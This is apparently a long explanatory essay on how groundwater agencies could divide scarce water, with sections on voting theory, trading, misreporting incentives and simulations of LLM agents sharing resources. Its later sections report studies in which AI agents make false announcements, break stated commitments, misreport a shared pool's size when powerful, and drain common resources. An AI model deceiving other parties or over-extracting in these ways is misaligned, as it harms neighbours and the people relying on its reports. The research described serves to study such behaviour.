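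Nash bargaining avoids such comparisons but breaks the fifth condition, because its ranking of two divisions depends on a third outcome, the fallback. Giving the town absolute priority breaks the fourth condition, because it makes the town what Arrow called a dictator, a party whose preferences always prevail. This is true even though the town is indifferent about everything beyond its first 15,000 acre-feet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a dictator in this technical sense need not be undemocratic.

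The first condition is also stronger than a water agency needs, because nobody expects a farm to vote for less water for itself. But relaxing it would not fix majority voting, since the cycle above arises among parties who each want only more water for themselves.

### Showing decision makers the options

An agent could calculate the efficient options and let people choose, instead of combining the parties' interests in advance. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error but keeps a separate score for each objective. It produces a set of policies (rules for what to do in each situation), each balancing the objectives differently.

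*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) explains why fixing the weights first is often impossible. A seriously ill patient can rarely say how much extra chance of a cure would justify a given side effect, but can choose between two treatments once a doctor describes them. Similarly, a water board may know which of two plans it prefers even if it can't put a price on a household's supply.

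*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a simulation of the Nile. Each month for 20 simulated years, a program decided how much water to release from each of four dams. It had four objectives: smaller irrigation shortages in Egypt, smaller irrigation shortages in Sudan, enough water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam to generate power, and more hydropower from Ethiopia's new dam.

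The researchers compared three learning programs with a method that water engineers already use, which evolves water-release rules over many generations. They scored each set of policies by its *hypervolume*, which grows as the policies get better and cover a wider range of trade-offs. The best learning program scored 68% as high as the engineers' method, and the other two scored 10% and 1% as high. The engineers' method also produced 327 policies on average, compared with at most 51 for the learning programs. It may have trained on 24 times as many simulated months as the learning programs, if each of its 20,000 evaluations covered a full 20-year run. However, the researchers set both training limits according to when progress seemed to level off.

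In the example basin, maximizing a weighted sum many times with different weights would find only five of the 361 efficient divisions, apart from ties, and none of the five is a compromise like proportional cuts. Alternating between extremes can produce the missing compromises on average, but if the farms got no water one year and 25,000 acre-feet the next, their trees would die in the first year. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore distinguish users who care about the average result from those who need an acceptable result every time, as a household with a shallow well does.

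A set of options also has to leave something out. Ten countries depend on the Nile, but the simulation has objectives for only three. Few boards could study 327 plans, so someone has to make a shortlist, as the staff did in Santa Cruz. Even so, a set of options seems better for a GSA than a hidden set of weights, because the people who choose can see what each party would lose.

### Letting users trade

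Under a trading system, nobody has to write a joint objective. The agency caps total pumping and gives each user an allocation, and users then buy and sell these allocations. Trades within a basin usually don't require moving water, because the seller pumps less and the buyer pumps more from its own wells.

In the example basin, the company and the town would together want 65,000 acre-feet at any price between $250 and $400. Only 60,000 exist, so competition would push the price up to $400, and the farms would sell all their water. The starting allocation would determine who pays whom, but it wouldn't change the final division, which would maximize total value with 45,000 acre-feet for the company, 15,000 for the town and none for the farms.

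| Starting allocation | Farms sell (thousand acre-feet) | Farms receive ($ million) | Company pays ($ million) | Town pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional cuts | 16.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Drinking water first | 15 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of zero | 22.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

After proportional cuts, the farms would receive more from selling their water than the $6.25 million they now earn by using it. Trading can therefore maximize total value and still compensate the party that loses its water. But the money goes to whoever holds the allocation. The California Water Commission warns that a landowner could sell the water from a leased field, leaving the tenant unable to farm it. The company might also pay much less than $400. As the only large buyer, it could offer the farms slightly over $250 and wait for them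 to accept.

A voluntary trade can harm neighbours even when both sides expect to gain. If the company pumps an extra 15,000 acre-feet from its own wells, the water table there will fall faster and nearby household wells may go dry. The commission's report describes several safeguards. A *buffer zone* bars purchases that would increase pumping near shallow wells or wetlands. *Directional trading* lets users in a sensitive area sell but not buy. An anonymous matching system pairs buyers with sellers, so a large grower can't refuse to deal with particular farms, and checks each trade against the rules. A mitigation plan pays to deepen wells or supply water when trading causes harm. The commission advises against trading at all where it is likely to harm vulnerable users and nobody can adequately repair the harm.

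If trading starts from the drinking-water-first allocation, a buffer zone that lets the company buy only 5,000 acre-feet would reduce total value from $33 million to $31.5 million. A plain sum of dollars would count that $1.5 million as a loss because it has no term for the wells the zone protects.

An 11-member committee that included disadvantaged communities, farms, cities and environmental interests designed a water market for the Mid-Kaweah GSA in California's San Joaquin Valley, according to Maven's Notebook's *CA WATER COMMISSION* (2025), although only landowners can trade. The GSA bans transfers into areas where water levels around disadvantaged communities are falling, but allows transfers out of them. In a pilot, landowners sold only 98 acre-feet, at an average of about $200, and many preferred to keep their water for a drought. That is too little trading to show whether the ban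 would protect those communities if demand for transfers were higher.

The Fox Canyon market, northwest of Los Angeles, opened to the whole basin in 2020 and enrolled over 80% of eligible users. A $1.8 million grant paid for meters that report from every well in real time. But users could save unused water for later years and pool several wells in one account, and after the 2022 water year the agency had trouble tracking the saved water. Trading was still on hold in August 2025. An AI agent could match buyers and sellers and check every trade against a buffer zone, but if the accounts were wrong, it would approve sales of water that the sellers did not have.

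In February 2026, four California state agencies released the *Interagency Workplan for Enabling and Incentivizing Well-Managed Groundwater Trading with Safeguards for Vulnerable Users* (*Groundwater Trading*, 2026). The vulnerable users are natural resources, small and medium-sized farms, and disadvantaged communities (California Water Commission, *Sustainable Groundwater Management Act*, 2026). The workplan offers a framework and possible state actions, and trading remains optional (California Department of Water Resources, *CWC SGMA Update*, 2026). The state also funds accounting software and runs a public database of local projects.

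The safeguards are mostly advice, because the state can't order a GSA to start a market or tell it how to run one. Officials drafting the workplan noted that SGMA has no explicit safeguards for people a market might harm. Maven's Notebook reports that state reviewers may not notice local damage from trading as long as the basin avoids the six undesirable results. The local board therefore decides whether to protect a household's well from a trade, and in much of the San Joaquin Valley that board answers mainly to landowners.

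### Which choices are technical

Once people have decided who the parties are, what rule divides the water and what the yield is, calculating each party's share is arithmetic, which an agent can do faster and more reliably than a committee. Other settings look just as technical but determine who gets the water.

One example is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for those who have less. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the planner raises each party's welfare to a power *r* between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. In a configuration file, *r* would look like any other parameter, but it affects how much water the farms get. If welfare is measured in dollars, they get about 6,000 acre-feet when *r* is 0.8 and 17,300 when it is 0.5. The town gets its full 15,000 in both cases.

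The Nash result also depends on how the parties are counted. The calculation treated the small farms as one party. If they are 50 separate farms with the same combined fallback of 5,000 acre-feet, the surplus of 20,000 splits 52 ways instead of three. The farms' total rises from 11,700 to 24,200, while the town's falls from 11,700 to 5,400. Counting every household separately would shift water back towards the town. Allocations based on proportional cuts or the sum of dollars do not change with the grouping, which is a practical argument for them where people might split up or merge to gain water.

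Even the yield is partly a political choice, because it depends on how much harm the local agency will accept. The California Water Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a state geologist saying that efforts to limit how much the land sinks could force agencies to change their sustainable yields, which are the basis of any trading programme. If the example basin's yield fell from 60,000 to 50,000 acre-feet, the highest-value division would take the whole 10,000 from the company, because it already gives the farms no water. Proportional cuts would take about 5,600 from the company, 2,800 from the farms and 1,700 from the town.

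## Learning what the parties want when they gain by misreporting

To apply any rule for dividing water, an agent needs figures from users who stand to gain or lose by the result. Under proportional cuts, the orchard company in the example basin gets 33,300 acre-feet if it reports its true use of 50,000. If it reports 70,000 and the agent calculates the cuts correctly from that figure, the company's share rises to 38,200, while the small farms fall from 16,700 to 13,600 and the town from 10,000 to 8,200.

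The small users have reason to exaggerate too. If everyone else reports honestly, adding 1,000 acre-feet to its form gets the company about 290 more, but the town would get about 550 more by doing the same. If everyone exaggerates by the same percentage, the shares don't change, but if one user stays honest while the others exaggerate, only that user loses water.

The other rules use different figures, and most of them reward a different false claim.

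| Rule | False claim | Claimant's water if honest (thousand acre-feet) | After the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional cuts | Company reports using 70, not 50 | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Highest total value | Farms say water is worth $401 an acre-foot, not $250 | 0 | 25 |
| Drinking water first | Town counts all of its 15 as drinking water, when only 6 is | 11.8 | 15 |
| Nash bargaining, fallbacks of 30, 5 and 5 | Company claims a fallback of 36, not 30 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
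| Nash bargaining, fallback of zero for everyone | Company reports using 70, not 50 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

### Pumping to build a record

The company could also pump 70,000 acre-feet to make its figure true. Where allocations are based on past use, this works as well as lying, and the meter readings would match the figure.

In 1949 the Supreme Court of California upheld the Raymond Basin settlement, which based rights on past pumping. According to the Water Education Foundation's *Prescriptive Rights*, users of other overdrafted basins then tried to pump as much as they could to build up a five-year record before anyone sued, though it names no particular pumper. In a 1975 case between Los Angeles and its neighbours, the same court warned that such rules may encourage a "race to the pumphouse". Los Angeles told the court that, had it known which years would count, it "could easily have engineered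 its pumping" to win a larger right.

The court thought that few users could do this, because only water put to reasonable use counted towards a right. A city with several sources could take more from its wells and less from its aqueduct, but a farm that relied on wells alone would have to find a use for the extra water.

The best-documented case is still the West Basin, where using 1949 as the base year rewarded users who had pumped more during the lawsuit. Some of that increase probably came from growing demand rather than strategy.

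It is less clear that growers have responded to SGMA in this way. In *How is SGMA affecting growers' planting and drilling decisions?*, Bruno and Hagerty compared farmland on either side of the boundaries between 73 pairs of neighbouring subbasins in the Central Valley. After adjusting for differences that existed in 2014, they found no detectable difference between growers facing deeper cuts and their neighbours in the rates of well drilling and orchard planting in 2020 and 2021. This is evidence against a rush concentrated where the cuts will be deepest. However, the comparison would miss a similar rush on both sides of a boundary, and the researchers did not measure pumping itself.

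### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that, in general, no rule can remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Arrow's theorem addresses a different question, which is whether a method can combine people's rankings into a coherent one.

A fixed procedure can turn several people's actions, such as voting or filling in a form, into one outcome. The procedure is *straightforward* if each person always has an action that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes and that the procedure leaves nothing to chance. Under these assumptions, a straightforward procedure must either let one person dictate the outcome or allow at most two outcomes. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that involve chance, showing that the straightforward ones must be lotteries over procedures about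 as unattractive as these.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) points out that the theorem also covers an agent that watches users instead of asking them. The agent's learning method is then the procedure, and the users' behaviour takes the place of votes. Designers can't rely on cheating being too hard to work out, because the researchers found a quick way to calculate the most profitable misleading behaviour for one widely used family of learning methods.

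They note that two well-known ways around the theorem are to let money change hands and to restrict what people can want. Suppose a board asks the parties how high to set a minimum water level, and each party prefers levels closer to its favourite. The company wants 80 feet, the farms 100 and the town 130. If the board takes the middle answer, it sets the level at 100 feet, and the town can't raise it by asking for 200. If the board took the average instead, asking for 200 would raise the level from 103 feet to 127.

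The theorem also doesn't apply to the last row of the table above, because each party cares only about its own water and wants no more than it now uses. The rule gives everyone an equal amount up to that limit, so the company gets 22,500 acre-feet whether it claims 50,000 or 500,000. But this protection fails if users can trade, because the town can then claim 20,000, receive 20,000 and sell the 5,000 it doesn't need. It also fails if the company can split into two firms, which would get 30,000 between them.

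### How an agent can learn from what people do

In an *assistance game*, a robot helps one person without knowing at first what that person wants. It learns by watching, and the person has every reason to teach it well because both will gain. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot serves several people with different payoffs:

1. Each person acts for a while and collects the payoff from those actions.
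2. The robot watches and infers what each person values.
3. The robot acts to make the sum of everyone's payoffs as large as possible.

A person can gain by misleading the agent. Suppose two growers share a pump, and the agent will run it each day for the average of the hours they demonstrate. One grower wants 10 hours and the other wants 6, so honest demonstrations give 8. If the first grower runs the pump for 14 hours while the agent is watching, the average becomes 10, which is what that grower wants.

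But the grower has to pay for those 14 hours. Fickinger and colleagues build this cost into each person's total payoff:

Total = *β* × (payoff from own actions) + (payoff from the robot's actions)

The number *β* (beta) measures how much the person's own actions matter compared with the robot's. Suppose payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. Anyone who chooses less than their best option loses at least 1, weighted by *β*, and can gain at most *M* from the robot in return. So if *β* > *M*, no one gains by misleading the robot, however it uses what it learns. If payoffs need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes *β* > *M*/*γ*, where *γ* (gamma) is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one.

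This condition is hard to meet. In a small simulated world with two people, one of them became honest only when *β* passed 100. Smaller values of *β* still help. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of the possible preferences gave a voter reason to vote strategically when voting had no direct consequences, compared with a ninth when *β* was 1.

The researchers give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Within a day, pranksters had it making racist remarks. They tweeted from anonymous accounts and faced almost no consequences, and the researchers argue that people writing from their work accounts would have behaved differently.

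### Whether the condition holds for pumpers

For most pumpers the condition probably fails. Suppose it costs the company $100 an acre-foot to pump water it doesn't need. Pumping an extra 20,000 acre-feet in the base year costs $2 million and raises its allocation by about 4,850 acre-feet, which is worth $1.9 million a year. The company recovers its money in just over a year and then profits for as long as the allocation lasts. If the agency uses five years of records, the company recovers its money in just over five years. The scheme would lose money only if the allocation expired within about as many years as the records covered, and water rights usually last much longer than that.

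*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the theory, has people act many times before the robot acts once. If a person's best option is worth 10 and the next best 8, the paper's result guarantees honest behaviour at least 90% of the time only after each person has taken more than 50 turns. An agent that divides groundwater would instead watch for a few years and then act for decades.

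The problem is worse with a user like Los Angeles. If well water and imported water serve a city almost equally well, the gap *γ* is tiny and the city loses almost nothing by switching to the wells. The model also assumes that a misleading demonstration harms nobody while it lasts. In a basin, pumping the company's 20,000 unneeded acre-feet would lower the water table for everyone else before the agent made any decisions.

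An agent can learn too little from people's choices even when they are honest. Suppose one person values three plans at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle plan has the highest total value, 0.8, but the agent would never see either person choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot reward each person only for options that person hasn't picked before, so that people also reveal their second and third choices. A water agency would struggle to manage a basin this way, but it could ask users to rank the plans.

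### Principals that compete for one model

In what economists call a *common-agency game*, several principals offer incentives to one shared agent. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) uses such a game to steer a language model without retraining it. The principals are objectives, each represented by a program that scores possible continuations of the model's answer. At each step, every principal sets an incentive for each continuation, and the model shifts towards those with the largest total. Whatever incentive a principal offers is deducted from its own payoff, and it may not exceed the principal's score times a weight set by the user.

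The researchers prove that the game has only one equilibrium policy, so the model's behaviour does not depend on which bargain the principals reach. The result matches a weighted sum of the scores, minus penalties for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Those penalties grow with the number of principals, so the model stays closer to its original behaviour when the same total score is split among more of them. For an agent managing water, that behaviour might well be the existing pattern of pumping.

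The caps limit each principal's influence, but they do not solve the problem of exaggeration. Although a scoring program cannot inflate its own score, the company could if it supplied the scores for its own interests, and higher scores would also raise its cap. The method therefore assumes that someone has already obtained honest scores and fair weights.

### When AI agents make the claims

Users may let AI agents report for them, and language models sometimes misstate their plans without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents compete in a simulated world. All ran on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The agents built up industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and drew down a shared natural resource. In some runs, each agent announced whom it would attack next, and the researchers compared about 18,700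 announcements with what the agents then did.

When the instructions did not mention lying, 44% of the announcements were false, compared with 65% when the instructions allowed it. Most false announcements were threats that an agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in no more than about 2% of cases. Showing agents a record of their neighbours' past honesty made these betrayals rarer but barely changed the overall rate of false announcements. Agents with that record preserved more of the shared resource (54% instead of 40% where the instructions did not permit lying).

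These figures probably overstate deliberate deceit. An agent announced its plans one turn and acted the next, after seeing its neighbours' new strength, so some mismatches may be changes of plan. The false statements were also about attacks, not about how much of a resource an agent needed or had used. The study gives a water agency reason to check what an AI agent submits, but it doesn't show how often such an agent would inflate a pumping record.

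### Measuring instead of asking

If an agent takes its figures from meters or satellite estimates, the company can't simply write 70,000 on a form. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, argue that users don't need to know all the facts when they start, as long as they can call on a court or an agency to find out and can share the cost. The West Basin's users did this when they relied on the state's engineers.

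Measurement can't correct for pumping that a user has inflated on purpose. An agency can avoid rewarding it by choosing base years that ended before anyone knew they would count, although this penalises a farm that was saving water then. Meters also can't show what water is worth to a town, or what the company would get if talks failed. Where users can't verify such claims, an agency would do better to choose a rule that doesn't depend on them.

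### Charging for claims

Payments can make honest reporting each user's best strategy if, as Fickinger and colleagues describe, each user bears the cost that its claim imposes on others. Suppose an agent in the example basin maximises total value and charges each user what its presence costs the rest. If everyone reports honestly, the company pays $6.25 million, because without it the farms would have had all their water. The town pays $4.5 million and the farms pay nothing. If the farms instead claim that their water is worth $401 an acre-foot, they get all 25,000 acre-feet but pay $10 million for water that earns them $6.25 million.

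The farms still end up with no water when they are honest. If the agency compensated them with the company's payment, they would again gain by misreporting, because the payment depends on what they say their water is worth. They could claim $399 an acre-foot and collect almost $10 million. Payments also favour the rich, because a poor household may offer little for water that it badly needs.

A simpler charge has worked in Orange County, south of Los Angeles. Blomquist reports that its users never divided up rights to the groundwater. The water district taxes pumping and spends the money on imported water to replace whatever users take beyond the safe yield. Since past pumping earns no fixed right, users have less reason to build a record of heavy pumping. The county kept more small pumpers than any of the other basins Blomquist studied, but its management costs per acre-foot were the highest.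 A basin with no outside water to buy could not copy this system.

### Fixing rights first

Once a court has fixed everyone's share, a user can no longer enlarge it by reporting or pumping more, so an agent installed afterward only has to apply the shares. But users then compete for larger shares before the judgment, as they did in the West Basin. Blomquist also concludes that fixing rights drove out many small pumpers, though nobody can separate this from the effect of urban growth.

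A groundwater sustainability agency can't take this step alone. SGMA leaves water rights unchanged, as Maven's Notebook's *Groundwater rights* (2018) stresses, so a court could later replace an agency's allocation. EDF, an environmental group, warns that plans to divide water by land ownership or past use could end up in court if users object. An agent that relied on such a plan would be working with provisional shares, and users would still have a reason to protect their claims.

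In the Main San Gabriel Basin, east of Los Angeles, each groundwater user has a right to a fixed share of the yield rather than a fixed volume, and a nine-member board sets the yield every year. An agent could recalculate the yield as conditions changed without asking users what they needed. But all the users would still gain from a higher estimate in the short run, and most of the data might come from their own wells.

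## Giving each user its own AI agent

An agent that divides the water for everyone has to learn what each user wants, and users can gain by misleading it. Most of that difficulty disappears if every user has its own agent. In the example basin, the orchard company, the small farms and the town would each have a program that acts only on that user's needs. A group of agents that each serve a different user of the same resource is called a *team*, even if the agents never cooperate.

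The company has every reason to be honest with its own agent, but no agent in the team has the job of protecting the aquifer. The town's agent must protect the town's wells but can't control the company's pumps. The company's agent, which does control them, has no instructions about those wells. This arrangement arises without anyone planning it whenever several neighbours separately buy an irrigation agent.

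*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which programs competing to collect training data for AI models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Nearly all the other evidence on teams comes from simulations.

### The fishing, pasture and pollution games

Many of these simulations build on GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

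1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the simulator carries out all the choices at once.
2. The simulator shows everyone's catch, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language.
3. If fewer than five tons of fish remain, the fishery collapses for good.
4. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

A group survives if the fishery lasts 12 months. Because the fish double, the agents can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If each agent catches 12 tons instead, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is too little for everyone to catch 12 again.

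In the pasture game, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the pollution game, each pallet of goods that a factory makes pollutes 1% of a river. The grass and the clean water double in the same way as the fish, so all three games have the same mathematics.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, survived in eight of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six, while most of the other models never reached the twelfth month. The instructions favoured neither greed nor restraint, and much of the failure seems to have come from poor reasoning about consequences. When asked to choose a catch on their own, no models picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock, extended survival by four months on average.

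Talking also helped, as agents built on the four best models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. But agreements among agents were easy to upset. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. That newcomer is the closest thing in GovSim to an agent that serves only one user.

### How newer models do

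Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents survived every run and caught close to the maximum sustainable amount. GPT-4o also survived every run, which suggests that its failures in 2024 came mainly from the other two games.

Mixed groups did worse when they had more weak models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always survived, because the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but cut back after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived in one run out of three. With three, it emptied the lake in the first month, before anyone could object. A basin would face the same risk, since farmers would choose their own agents.

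In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, groups of GPT-5, o3 and several other models preserved a shared pool for all 12 rounds in every run when the agents had equal power. However, the rules made restraint easier than in GovSim. Taking $3 from the pool earned an agent one point but reduced its shared returns by three quarters of a point, so it gained only a quarter of a point that round.

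Other recent models did worse in a harder fishing game, in which any agent that runs out of fish starves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Every agent survived all 12 rounds in only 52.5% of runs, although the lake could feed everyone. Newer models can therefore do well in some versions of the game, but they have not solved the general problem of managing a shared resource.

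Agents also don't always do what they say they will. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), three agents share a lake that can bear a total catch of nine fish, and each announces its catch before taking it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take none and then took five, reasoning that the others' restraint made this safe. If all three had reasoned that way, they would have taken 15. Not every broken announcement was greedy. In another case, the same model announced that it would take two fish and took none.

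### A shared electricity reserve

An agent can also hurt its own user by overusing a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four customers who produce spare electricity by day and need power at night. Each customer has an agent instructed to keep that customer's power on for as long as possible. After using its stored power, each customer still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve, or 11 in total.

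The reserve refills each day by an amount that depends on how full it is:

Refill = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

Here *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours, and *r* sets how fast it refills. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. In the tightest of four conditions, it regains 9.17 kilowatt-hours when it holds 30 but only about 6.9 when it holds 15, so overuse makes the shortage worse. At the half-full level, each agent could have kept the reserve steady by asking for about half a kilowatt-hour less each night.

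The agents couldn't talk or see what the others took, but their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 agents ran for 24 rounds. When the daily refill could cover demand, all three models kept the reserve at or close to the half-full level. In the tightest condition, the average reserve fell below that level by rounds five to seven. Over the whole run, it averaged 39% to 58% below the half-full level, depending on the model. The customers then had to buy more power from the grid.

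To find out whether this was avoidable, the researchers calculated what users would do if each cared only about its own supply. Such users would preserve the reserve if each round mattered 95% as much to them as the one before, but at 90% they would drain it in the tightest condition. A shortage ten rounds away counts for 60% of a shortage today at the higher figure and 35% at the lower. The agents behaved more like the impatient users, even though they were told to keep the power on for as long as the run lasted. Each agent therefore failed its own customer as well as the other three. An irrigation agent could make the same mistake if its owner judges it by this year's power bill.

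### Hundreds of agents

The experiments described so far had three to five agents, far fewer than the number of pumpers in most basins. Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and turn them into short programs. The models wrote half the strategies under instructions to put the group first and half under instructions to be selfish. This method makes large groups practical and lets people inspect a strategy before anyone uses it.

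In the shared-resource game, each agent takes either a moderate share or twice as much. If every agent takes the moderate share, the resource grows back completely, but if they all take double, it is gone after one round. Agents can't talk to each other, and they see only how many others took the moderate share.

The researchers then let 512 simulated users change agents. Each user compared results with another user chosen at random and tended to copy the model and instructions that had earned more. After 2,000 generations, welfare in groups of four was 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best, and 56% of users had public-spirited agents. In groups of 64, those figures were 15% and 19%.

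Group size matters because public-spirited agents do best when they meet only each other. If half of all users have such agents, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of them, while a group of 64 has almost no chance. In a mixed group, the selfish agents usually earn more, so other users copy them. Even when every agent in a group of 64 was a Gemini agent instructed to put the group first, welfare reached only about 50%.

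Real farmers would not switch agents based on earnings alone, and they can talk to each other. A few large pumpers may also matter more than the total number of pumpers, as they did in the West Basin.

### When one agent has more power

Large pumpers pose a different danger, which Borah tested with four agents sharing a pool of $120. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to the original amount, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. When the agents have equal power, all four choose at once and may take up to $30 each. A *boss* has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A *king* also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the fourth version, only the king knows the size of the pool, and he can mislead the others about it.

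| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can misreport the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures show how often the pool lasted 12 rounds, in five runs of each kind. Choosing last was enough to cut the average survival rate from 90% to 47%, even though a boss can take no more than anyone else. The limit on how much a boss can take also mattered, since GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king.

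In the example basin, the company could be in the king's position, because its deep wells would still work after the farms' and the town's had gone dry. If most of the basin's measurements came from the company's wells, its agent would also have the misreporting king's advantage.

### Agents that leave capacity unused

A team can also waste a resource by using too little of it. This could happen in a basin after a wet winter or a new recharge project, if the official figures arrive late. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with two computer servers. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could handle two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds and could then handle six a round, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

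The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. In one test with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the agents never tried server A in 1,152 decisions when the instructions didn't mention recovery. Giving them a more detailed status report and a 69-word explanation that the server might recover led 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents to try it.

In another test, nine jobs remained, and the agents learned that server A had just completed a job. All nine Haiku agents chose A, which finished six jobs, while server B sat idle and could have finished two more. An agent that joined the other eight at A had a six-in-nine chance of success but would have been certain to succeed at B, so following the others was worse for its own user too. All five models tested left capacity unused in this way.

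Agents built on the same model tend to respond alike to the same information, and trying to predict one another doesn't help if each just reproduces its own reasoning. In two studies, giving the agents different numbers or roles helped. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying how to use it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and finished more jobs. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had each agent work out a division of the whole task and then take the part that matched its publicly known role. In GovSim without communication between agents, this raised the total gain to 400, from 207 when agents tried to predict each other.

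### How a good average can hide a loss

When agents make similar choices in this way, the people who use them can end up worse off than their neighbours. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, commuters choose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of *N* commuters take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so every trip takes 60 minutes when the roads are equally full.

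Fifty GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 64 minutes per trip when a daily tip named the road with less traffic the day before. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd that road, about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The pattern lasted for 100 rounds. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also avoided the road named in the tip more often after the warning, but they did not settle on one road.

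Groups of only people stayed close to an even split when given the same warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. That works out to an average of 71 minutes for the whole group, an improvement on 95, but people who had handed the choice to an agent would have spent 36 minutes longer on the road, on average, than those who chose for themselves.

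In a basin, agents built on the same model might all pump less after a drought warning, while neighbours who run their own pumps continue as before. Total pumping could look moderate even though the farms using agents had borne most of the cuts.

### Agents that write their own laws

The people near Los Angeles escaped a similar trap by making rules, and Rehm let agents do the same in a version of the fishing game where they can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect automatically and remains in force.

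The five agents each need seven units of fish a round, for a total of 35. The lake can supply 50 units in one version of the game, and it shrinks during play in the other two.

| Sustainable catch at the end | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Survival here means lasting 12 rounds without anyone starving. The gain in the abundant lake is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance. In the two shrinking lakes, laws made almost no difference.

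A catch of 28 units feeds exactly four agents. Laws that would have expelled a named agent made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed. Rehm then put one expulsion law to the vote repeatedly, changing only when it would take effect. The law received 8% of the votes when it expelled a member at once, so that voters saw the name, and 55% when the expulsion would come in a later crisis and voters saw no name.

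Water users may also approve a rule more easily when it is hard to see who would lose from it, as with the West Basin's choice of base year. An agent that drafts or summarises a pumping rule should therefore show each voter how the rule would affect different users in a drought.

Two changes raised survival in the smallest lake to 27.5%. One was giving the models more time to reason, but every success then involved expelling a member. The other was starting each group with a treasury of 100 units, which let ten of 40 groups keep all five members alive. Imported water served the same purpose near Los Angeles.

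### Elected leaders and penalties

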